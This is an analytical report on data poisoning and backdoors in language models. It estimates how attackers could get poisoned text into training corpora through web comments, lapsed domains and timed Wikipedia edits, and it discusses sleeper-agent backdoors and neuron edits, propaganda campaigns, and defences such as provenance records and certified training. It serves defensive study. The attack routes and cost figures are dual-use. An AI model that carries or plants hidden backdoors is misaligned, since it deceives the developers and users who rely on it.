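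A developer could also train a small model on the same corpus first and scan that. Training a model with a twentieth of the parameters would take about a twentieth of the compute. The small model might learn the same backdoor, since 250 documents were enough at every size in the 2025 experiments. But the small models in those experiments trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, and a small model trained on a large model's whole corpus would far exceed that. A small model may also fail to learn the more dangerous backdoors, which worked far less often in Hu and colleagues' smallest terminal agent than in their largest.

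## How outsiders' text gets into a corpus

An attacker outside the company developing a model has to publish text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it and the company's filters keep it. The inclusion probability, p, is the chance that text published this way ends up in the final training corpus. The lower p is, the more documents an attacker has to publish to reach a threshold of 250 in the corpus, and the less worrying that threshold is.

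### The estimate for public comments

Graf and colleagues estimated p for comments that strangers post on other people's web pages. They split it into three factors, each of which covers only the pages that passed the step before:

p = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they used saved copies of pages without posting anything on real websites. They replaced the existing comments with short poisoned questions and answers, extracted the text, and ran it through the Olmo 3 filters. The table applies their rates to a million randomly chosen pages.

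| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of a million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together keep about 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so p is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. This value of p gives the 190,000 attempts calculated earlier for 250 documents.

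A comment's content has little effect on whether its page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not significantly improve. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is a small part of a page. The filters keep poisoned comments out mainly by discarding most pages.

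### How firm the 190,000 is

The figure is for pages tried at random, about 97% of which have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts. Any single site owner would find it hard to recognise a campaign if that many comments were spread over thousands of websites.

Other omissions make the attack look easier than it is. A page can show comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, Graf and colleagues found that visitors could post without an account on only 23%. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, p would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 comments would take roughly 820,000 random attempts. Attackers can create accounts, so the true number is probably between that and the earlier estimate. The estimate also leaves out moderators and spam filters, which a saved page doesn't show,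 and assumes the comment is already there when the crawler visits. WordPress ran 85% of the pages in the separate count, so better spam protection in WordPress alone could lower p across much of the web.

The filtering rate comes from a single open pipeline, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that between 0.1% and 50.8% of the same poisoned text survived, depending on the pipeline. The Olmo 3 filters remove many pages for reasons other than quality. The English filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, and a developer who wanted text in every language wouldn't use it. If the pipeline omitted that filter but was otherwise unchanged, p would be about 0.33%. Companies that run their own crawlers may also collect different pages than Common Crawl does. The true value of p for a commercial model could easily be ten times higher or lower than 0.13%.

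Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Olmo 3 documents. The comparison sounds more alarming than it should because it assumes an attacker who has commented on every page that takes comments. That would be about 73 million pages in a crawl as large as the one from August 2026.

They also expect the danger to be greater for languages with little text online, where fewer comments could make up a large share of the training text. This applies mainly to planted opinions and false facts, and less to backdoors with rare triggers.

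### Whether 250 comments equal 250 documents

To estimate whether an attack would succeed from the probability that planted text is included, Graf and colleagues use Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents. But the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' study averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, and sat inside longer pages of ordinary text.

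250 comments would contain about 12,500 poisoned tokens, 3% of the 420,000 in the documents that made models write gibberish. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments and more than six million random attempts. If it depends on the number of gradient steps that include some poison, 250 comments might be enough, although each step would contain only about 50 poisoned tokens. The 2025 experiments can't show which number matters. Hu and colleagues' failure with 250 short documents can't either, because their backdoor was much harder to learn than gibberish.

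Nobody appears to have trained a model on a corpus containing 250 poisoned comments, so the claim that 190,000 attempts could implant a backdoor combines two measurements that may not be compatible. Graf and colleagues didn't test this in their own training runs. They planted brand preferences rather than a backdoor, and they used more poison: at least about 26,000 tokens (roughly 500 comments), and at least 520,000 tokens (some 10,000 comments) in the largest model.

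### Advertisements don't arrive

Advertising networks also place outsiders' text on millions of pages, often without the site owner approving each advertisement. Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach a corpus.

Of about 1.06 million advertising slots examined on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl, about 93% were empty placeholders, and none held a text advertisement. Common Crawl saves the code that a website first sends but doesn't run the scripts in it. Advertising networks fill their slots only when a browser runs those scripts.

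Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them were frames whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all topic links generated by Google or stray code, and none came from an advertiser. The networks built these barriers for their own reasons, and a change in technology could remove the protection they happen to give training data. The test did not cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site owner places directly.

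### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of it in pages that had passed all the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish following a trigger survived in only 1.2% of 257 documents, and text that repeated the user's question after a trigger survived in 1.0% of 310. Harmful answers survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, so a model could no longer learn from most of these documents to connect the trigger with harmful answers. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

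If 250 documents with the gibberish backdoor were rewritten this way, about three would still work as intended, far fewer than the 100 that failed to implant it in the 2025 experiments. Rewriting is therefore a promising defence against backdoors with strange triggers, and the developer doesn't need to know which documents are poisoned. But of 250 documents with a planted claim, about 163 would keep it.

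Rewriting pages before training has two obvious gaps as a defense. It gives little protection to a developer who also trains on the original pages. And the triggers in this test were odd strings that a model asked for good English tends to drop. The test did not include a trigger like Hu and colleagues' more effective one, a company's name in a file path, which a careful paraphrase might well keep.

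### Two older routes

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of how poison could reach a dataset. It describes two routes, both of which depend on a gap between when somebody checks the content and when a developer saves it.

One route is through datasets that contain only a list of web addresses. Many image collections work this way, because storing and sharing hundreds of millions of images is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. The list stays fixed, but the content at an address can change. When a domain registration expires, someone else can buy the domain and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images with captions, for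 $60.

That is about 40,000 images, and far fewer were enough to do damage. For each of ten targets, the team replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of the dataset. The trained model misclassified the targeted image as planned in 60% of cases.

The other route affects datasets built from snapshots of pages anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it. Wikipedia produced its snapshots on a public, predictable schedule, so a vandal could time an edit to be captured. The team estimated from past edits and snapshots, without changing any articles, that bad edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could have ended up in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%.

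These are estimates of what the timing allows. Wikipedia also limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, so Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach such shares. But if an attack needs only a small number of documents, even a much lower share is a concern. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the cleaned Olmo 3 pool, or about 6.7 million documents, and 6.5% of those is around 430,000. If these obstacles stopped 99.9% of the edits, about 430 would still get through.

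Developers have partly closed the first route. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The team also gave the most widely used download tool an option to check these hashes. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared lacked hashes.

Enforcing hashes also rejects many usable images, because most changes to images are harmless. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed the rest. A strict check would have discarded all of those, and the maintainers of LAION-400M made hash checking optional to avoid such losses.

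For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed saving articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until moderators had time to undo bad edits. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the team does not report any change to the snapshots.

Neither remedy carries over to Common Crawl. Its archive stores the pages themselves, so they can't change between the crawl and the download, but nobody has checked them first. There is no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderator to wait for. Ordinary pages can also change completely for good reasons, so a large change is only weak evidence of poisoning.

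### Poisoned search results are not poisoned training data

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and most news reports of poisoned AI describe false pages that reached an answer this way rather than through training. The result may look the same to users, but a company can block a bad website from its search tool at once, whereas it can't easily remove a document's effect from a trained model.

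Timing often shows whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through live search. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Companies don't retrain and release their models that quickly, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, even though the title of Schneier's post refers to training data.

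Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that sellers of peptides spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence what AI tools recommend. This is close to the comment route that Graf and colleagues studied, although the target was search. The case shows that businesses will post comments in bulk to influence AI answers, which makes the comment route less hypothetical.

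In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search answers stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Members of a Reddit community that tries to feed misinformation to AI models had been spreading the story about Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the error partly on this campaign and partly on how poorly the tool combined sources. The error is good evidence that activists can mislead a search tool, but not that they changed a model.

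### Campaigns aimed at training

Activists are also trying to get text into training data. Poison Fountain, the source of the faulty documents tested in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, began in January 2026 and asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to its material. A single source told *The Register* that the group's members work for major US AI companies, a claim Futurism repeated. The Reddit community behind the rabies story is larger. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

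SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by research in which small amounts of malicious data were enough to affect a model. But that research does not fit the project's aim very well. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the poisoned share of the tokens, not on a fixed number of documents.

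Governments and their contractors have larger budgets and a more modest goal, which is to change what models say about particular subjects. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) describes "Project 2026", in which the Kremlin-linked Social Design Agency created thousands of fake websites and copies of Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. This source is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, and it doesn't show that any of the text reached a training corpus.

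A year earlier, the research company NewsGuard had found that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from Russian propaganda sites. Maxwell (2025) covered the finding in *Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*. A chatbot that cites a page has usually just looked it up, so this too may be mostly a search problem.

### Traces in a corpus and a released model

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), provides much better evidence about training. The lab searched Common Crawl for known propaganda and then tested whether a released model had memorised any of it.

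They found that by November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, up from 37 a year earlier. If these pages passed a developer's filters as often as the comment pages did, about 2,200 would remain. This estimate is rough because a developer could block the whole site by name, and some of the pages may be near-copies of each other.

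The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base. Its training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its pages, so the researchers used older material. When they gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

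Other campaigns left less behind. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a website run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model could not reproduce any of the text the researchers tested. Glassbridge, a network that distributes Chinese state media, used scripts to load its articles, so the archived copies were empty, for the same reason that advertisements don't reach the corpus. Its press releases didn't depend on scripts, and the model reproduced one almost verbatim.

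DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model's training data. The conclusion is surely right, given how much developers filter, but the test doesn't prove it, because a recitation test can confirm that a text was in the training data but can't rule it out. Wei and colleagues found that models mostly memorise repeated text, so Llama could have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages once each without being able to recite them.

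DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" also needs some qualification. The RT article shows that propaganda reached a widely used model's training data and that the model memorised it. The researchers did not test whether the model treats the claim as true or brings it up when someone asks about Ukraine. RT also published the article openly for human readers, so its presence in the data is little evidence of whether a deliberate attempt to poison a model would succeed.

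None of these campaigns is known to have put a backdoor into a deployed model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison two image datasets, by comparing the current images with the originals and checking whether the domains had changed hands. The only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller that was showing advertisements. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one route, several years ago. Outsiders can't run a similar check on the text used to train most commercial models, because the companies don't publish their corpora.

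## Provenance controls compared with content review

Developers can also keep poison out by refusing sources that might carry it, whatever the text looks like. The most detailed official advice on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA announced the guidance on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) and encouraged federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Most of these organisations use AI systems rather than train large ones, so some of the advice is hard to follow at the scale of a web corpus.

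The NSA suggests that when there are only a few poisoned examples, adding clean data can "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after this guidance, Souly and colleagues reported that clean data made little difference in that situation. Adding clean data may still help against damage that depends on the poisoned share of the data. The rest of the guidance, which mostly concerns where data comes from and who has handled it, remains more reliable.

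### Approved-source lists

The NSA advises organisations to use only authoritative sources where possible. A developer can enforce this by keeping a list of approved websites and discarding pages from all other sites before any content filtering. The list excludes sites that attackers set up, such as networks of fake news pages, as well as comments posted on unapproved sites.

A developer who followed the advice literally would lose nearly all of their training documents. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3 and all of those in two other well-known corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Without it, about 300 million of Olmo 3's 9.97 billion documents would remain. The share of tokens lost would be smaller, because the remaining documents include long academic papers.

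Approving individual websites is a compromise that requires far fewer checks than reviewing every page, because the August 2026 crawl averages 53 pages per host. At one minute per host or page, one person working full time would still need about 335 years to check all 40.2 million hosts, and about 18,000 years to read every page. In practice, a developer would either have software rate the sites or approve only the largest.

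Approvals also go out of date. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a website's content or a data vendor's cleaning procedure can change without notice. The change then enters the next dataset undetected unless the developer has recorded what the source looked like when they collected it.

The NSA has doubts about lists for crawled data and calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It recommends relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would work poorly for text, because a campaign that posts comments on thousands of websites could pass the test, while a legitimate page with original information would fail because it appears only once. The NSA advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use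 it until better infrastructure exists.

### Unaltered data and honest authors

If a publisher releases a file's cryptographic hash, anyone can check whether their copy is identical. A digital signature also shows who released the file. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and others verify the signature with the matching public key. The NSA wants data owners to sign the original version of a dataset and everyone who revises it to sign their changes.

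Provenance controls protect data after someone checks it and before a developer uses it. They stop attackers from replacing files on a server. When a dataset is a list of web addresses, they also stop attackers from buying expired domains on the list and substituting their own content.

A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the signer was honest. If a supplier adds 250 poisoned documents to a dataset and then signs it, every copy will pass verification. The NSA acknowledges that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can't show whether the content is true. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly concludes that signatures, hashes and records of origin improve transparency but do not by themselves show that a system behaves safely.

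Checking hashes discards no usable data when the file is a finished dataset, which shouldn't change at all. It discards a lot of usable data when applied to live web content, as Carlini and colleagues found with images that websites had only resized.

Recording a hash is also useless if the software never checks it. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four widely used coding agents, which security researchers disclosed in September 2026. Plugin marketplaces had locked each plugin to the hash of a reviewed version, but the agents never checked that the code they ended up with matched it. A tool that downloads training data could easily have the same flaw.

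### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed random ordering and delays to stop vandals from timing their edits to Wikipedia's snapshots, which come out twice a month. If the site copied its articles in random order over that whole period, the chance of catching a bad edit would be about

h / W

where h is how long the edit stays up and W is the length of the copying period. For edits that last an hour and a period of two weeks, that is 1/336, or 0.3%. Getting 250 of them into the snapshot would take about 84,000 edits, and moderators would surely notice that many.

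Neither remedy removes any clean documents, although a delay makes the text slightly older. Both still depend on content review, because they work by giving a site's volunteers more time to recognise bad edits. The NSA warns that subtle edits can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model. An edit like that might stay up for years, and then neither a random order nor a delay would keep it out of the training data.

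### Comments, forums and caps on a single source

A developer can remove comments while extracting text from web pages, or drop every page that has any. Graf and colleagues detected comments on only 3.4% of crawled pages, so even dropping whole pages would lose little data. But strangers also write the main content of forums and Wikipedia, and removing all of that would lose far more, including a great deal of practical advice.

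Down-weighting is a gentler option. If a developer includes only a fraction w of the documents from such sources, about 250w of 250 poisoned documents remain. With w = 0.4, that is 100, the number that failed to implant the gibberish backdoor. Randomly deleting 60% of the entire corpus would also leave about 100, but limiting the deletion to pages with comments removes only about 2% of all pages. The protection is modest, because an attacker could offset it by posting two and a half times as many comments.

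A cap on the number of documents from each source would have to be absolute, such as 100 documents, to be useful against poisoning. A cap set as a percentage of the corpus doesn't stop an attack that needs only a small, fixed number of documents. In a corpus of a billion documents, a cap of 0.01% allows each source 100,000, which is 400 times what the attacker needs.

Capping each website at 100 documents would remove nearly all of Wikipedia's roughly 6.7 million documents from the Olmo 3 pool. A developer would have to exempt large, valuable sites, which are also attractive targets. An attacker could get around the cap by using three websites instead of one, unless the developer could tell that they had the same owner. Caps make more sense against propaganda and other poison whose effect grows with its share of the text.

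### Signed records of processing

A signed processing record lists the files that went into a step, the program that processed them and the files that came out, with a hash for each. Whoever ran the step signs the record, and the records form a chain from the crawl to the training run. The NSA recommends keeping the records in an append-only database, where people can add entries but not change old ones. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and look for changes.

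Signed hash records make it hard to add documents to a corpus unnoticed after filtering, because the files would no longer match the last signed entry. Keeping these records removes no training data and takes little storage. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for the whole Olmo 3 pool would take up about 320 gigabytes.

Processing records can be even more useful after an attack. Once an auditor has found one poisoned document, they can use the records to find out where it came from, what else came from there and which models were trained on it. The developer can then remove the whole source, including poisoned documents that no filter would have detected.

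The method works less well for trained models. An auditor can usually rerun a filter on the same input and check that the output has the same hash. Training the same model twice doesn't produce exactly the same parameters, so, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, an auditor can't use a model's hash to check whether the described procedure produced it. They add that SLSA and in-toto, two standard frameworks for signed records of how software was made, can't represent a model's ancestry, which may include several other models and datasets, each from a different organisation.

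### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Hu and colleagues studied poison in web text because they assume that post-training data is usually private and safe. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, are less confident that it is safe. In *Trained to betray*, they discuss how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Developers who download post-training data or models from public repositories are trusting the people who uploaded them.

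Downloaded checkpoints need their own controls because they can contain a backdoor even if all the data the developer adds is clean. In tests described in ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a backdoor in a base model survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. An attacker may not need training data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into one with a hidden malicious behaviour. Even a complete record of the training data would not include this edit. The same research found that frontier AI agents can detect such edits as anomalies in the model's weights.

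A hash published by the original developer would expose any later edit to a model's weights. But many models on public sites are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of others, so their weights legitimately differ from the original's. The NSA recommends asking providers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" limits the value of this promise, because a provider who has never found the poison can sign it in good faith.

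Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite about a hundred such models that researchers found in February 2024 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A scanner can look for that code, but it would miss a learned backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a backdoor involves no malicious code.

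### The argument for provenance

The case for preferring provenance controls to content review has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack may need only a few hundred documents.
2. Those documents can read like ordinary text.
3. Controls on sources work the same way however a document reads.
4. They therefore raise an attacker's costs where content review can't.

The evidence for small numbers is good, at least for simple backdoors with rare triggers. But a small number makes source controls harder too, because one bad source may be enough. If a developer admits M sources and each has an independent probability ε of being bad, the chance of admitting at least one bad source is

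1 − (1 − ε)^M

If each of 1,000 sources independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 63%. With 100 sources, it is still about 10%. If an attack needed 0.1% of a billion documents, one bad source would have to supply a million of them, which few websites could do unnoticed. If it needed only 250, almost any website could supply them. The number can be smaller still for code models, according to AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. It cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 planted a working backdoor, and warns that a single compromised code repository can be enough.

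Poison can look ordinary. One of the documents that Hu and colleagues show is a programmer's note about a routine repair. However, their backdoor worked reliably only with about 500,000 documents, while the 250 documents in the 2025 experiments consisted mostly of random text. The premises that poison can look ordinary and that a small number of documents is enough are each well supported, but by different experiments. If poison that works in small numbers is always conspicuous, content review could catch it, and the argument for provenance controls would be much weaker. The fine-tuning results on number lists suggest that developers shouldn't rely on such poison being conspicuous.

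The third premise is true of the check itself, because checking a list or a hash gives the same result for gibberish as for fluent prose. But a source's reputation is only a substitute for knowing what it contains, and there are several ways the reputation can fail to match the contents.

Trusted websites accept edits and comments from strangers, as Wikipedia does, and attackers also take over accounts. In June 2026, Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after hackers planted malware there, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. In November, two malicious releases of Microsoft's framework for building AI agents appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that the releases stole login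 credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automation service. Neither attack aimed to poison training data, but most developers would have approved Microsoft as a source, and someone who can change its code could also plant text for a crawler to collect.

The NSA also warns about insiders, and recommends its signed database partly so that no one person can change data undetected. The database records an insider's change but doesn't show whether it is malicious. Requiring a second person to sign each change would at least force two people to cooperate.

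Text written by a model can inherit faults from the model's input. ServiceNow describes how this can happen when developers collect training examples by having an agent carry out tasks. A hidden instruction in a web page or tool makes the agent do something harmful, but the agent still completes its main task, so the developer saves the run as a good example. The developer would correctly record its own agent as the source. Similarly, when Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite pages containing planted claims, most of the claims survived. A useful provenance record therefore has to list both the original page and the model that rewrote it.

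These objections weaken the conclusion without refuting it. One real advantage of provenance controls is that attackers can't easily rehearse against them. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text, and so can reword it until it passes. Rewording doesn't help get a website onto an approved list, and taking over a trusted publisher's account takes skill and risks discovery. Nobody appears to have measured how much harder these obstacles make an attack. Source controls will probably stop people who can only post comments or buy old domains, but they are less likely to stop a government with time to build up a trusted source.

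### The same attack by four routes

Suppose 250 poisoned documents would reach the final corpus if the developer did nothing. The table compares four routes they could take. Suppose also, for illustration, that software removes 90% of comments and moderators undo 90% of the bad edits before a delayed snapshot comes out.

| Route | Provenance control | Poisoned documents left | Clean data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
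| Comments on many websites | Remove comments from pages | 25 | Comments on about 3.4% of crawled pages |
| A lapsed domain | Drop pages collected after the domain changed hands | None if the records show the change, otherwise 250 | Honest pages on resold domains |
| Edits to a trusted site | Delay the snapshot | 25 | None, but the text is older |
| A purchased dataset | Verify the supplier's signature | 250 | None |

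No single control works on all four cases. An approved-source list might miss all of them if the comments and edits are on approved sites, the domain was approved before it lapsed, and the supplier has a good reputation. The purchased dataset is the hardest case. A signature helps if somebody tampered with the files after the supplier signed them. But if the poison was already there, the only provenance control that works is refusing the dataset, which means the developer loses all of its data.

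Content review, by contrast, depends mostly on what the documents say. A perplexity filter would probably remove nearly all of the gibberish if it arrived as whole documents through a lapsed domain or a purchased dataset. It would do much worse on comments. A page of 1,000 tokens with an ordinary perplexity of 30, of which 50 tokens are replaced by random ones from a vocabulary of 200,000, has an overall perplexity of about

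30^0.95 × 200,000^0.05 ≈ 47

That is not unusual, since the median for web text in *Anti-AI in the Wild* was 42. The developer would have to score each paragraph separately to notice the comment. If the poison is fluent prose, ordinary filters would miss most of it on every route.

Provenance controls and content review work much better together. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, a reader has to go through about 1.2% of the documents, which is 12 million in an unlabelled corpus of a billion. If the poison is in a purchased dataset of 50,000 documents and the developer knows which documents those are, the reader has to go through about 600. If it is in pages with comments, which make up 3.4% of the corpus, the number is around 400,000. The reader still has to recognise the poison, but a person can spend an hour on each of 600 documents, which is impossible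 with millions.

This suggests using different checks for different sources. Small datasets from individual suppliers are worth reading carefully, because a few hundred poisoned examples make up a noticeable part of them. For open web text, where reading is hopeless, it makes more sense to remove comments, check when domains changed hands and keep records that make it quick to remove poisoned documents.

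### Certified training

A developer can also accept that some poison will get in and limit what it can do. Certified training mathematically guarantees that changing up to a certain number of training examples can't change a model's answer. The NSA recommends an informal version of this, combining several models so that poison affects only some of them.

In the usual method, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every answer. An altered example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, no change to k examples can alter the result as long as

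V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If 400 out of 500 models vote for one answer and 60 for the next, the lead is 340 and the answer is safe against 169 altered examples. The proof holds whatever those examples contain, whether gibberish, fluent prose or lists of numbers, and the developer doesn't have to find any of them.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended certification against poisoning from simple classification to text, where every token depends on the ones before it. It distinguishes stability, meaning that the output can't change at all, from validity, meaning that it can't change to a particular harmful output. Suppose that 300 of 500 models vote for a safe answer, 150 for another safe answer and 50 for a harmful one. An attacker could bring the two safe answers level by changing 75 votes, but would need to change 125 to bring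 the harmful answer level with the winner, and the second number matters more to most users.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right tool for a request, each on 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the tool the group voted for. That is almost exactly the number of poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments, but it is also close to the maximum guarantee possible with 500 models, because 250 changed votes produce a tie even if all the models originally agree. No request in the test was therefore guaranteed safe against 250 altered examples. Such a guarantee would take at least 501 models in complete agreement.

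The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request, instead of the 0.3 seconds a single model takes. Running them in parallel removes the delay but takes hundreds of times as much hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model let the copies share most of their calculations and made the group about six times as fast, but it lowered the median guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

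The guarantees were much weaker for safety training, where the team used only 20 models. By the formula above, 20 votes can protect against at most nine altered examples. At that level, even with the best voting method, the first token of the answer was guaranteed to stay the same for 42% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model. The guaranteed stretch of unchanged text averaged about one token.

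Guarantees against specific unsafe answers looked better. With nine altered examples, the model was guaranteed not to start the unsafe answer on at least 93% of prompts. This figure was calculated over batches of 100 prompts, where the attacker has to spread a limited number of changes across the whole batch. It doesn't identify which prompts are safe, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who cares about only one. When each prompt was assessed separately, between 26% and 55% were safe.

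Voting works better against real attacks than the guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the safety-training data to make models favour particular companies or political subjects. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but at most 5.7% of the time on groups of 20 models. The groups did better in every comparison.

None of these guarantees covers pretraining. All 500 models in the tool test started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. The guarantees also apply only to the exact prompts tested, so they don't cover those prompts with a trigger added. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems they leave open. A company could calculate the margin for each request as it arrives and treat a close vote as a warning, but it would have to run all the models every time.

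Applying the method to pretraining would mean training at least 501 models, each on a separate part of the corpus. The largest 2025 experiment used 260 billion tokens, so each part would have about 520 million, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters by the Chinchilla rule. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would give each part 66 billion, enough for about 3.3 billion parameters. These models would be far weaker than one trained on the whole corpus, and all 501 would rarely agree on the next word of an open-ended answer.

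The constant number of poisoned documents at least helps the defender here. The number of models needed depends on the number of planted documents, not the size of the corpus, so as corpora grow, each part gets larger and each model gets better. The formula is also very pessimistic, because it is based on the assumption that a single document can compromise a whole model. In the 2025 experiments, 100 documents weren't enough to backdoor models of about this size. If the developer assigned documents to the 501 parts at random, an attacker might need more than 50,000 poisoned documents to plant the gibberish backdoor in a majority of the models.

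Developers could combine this method with provenance control by keeping each source within one part. The guarantee would then depend on the number of bad sources instead of the number of bad documents. If 20 models all agreed, their answer would be safe against nine fully poisoned parts, whether each contained 250 poisoned documents or a million. The models would probably agree less often, since each would learn from different kinds of text. Poisoned comments would also remain a problem, because a campaign that posted them on thousands of websites could reach every part.
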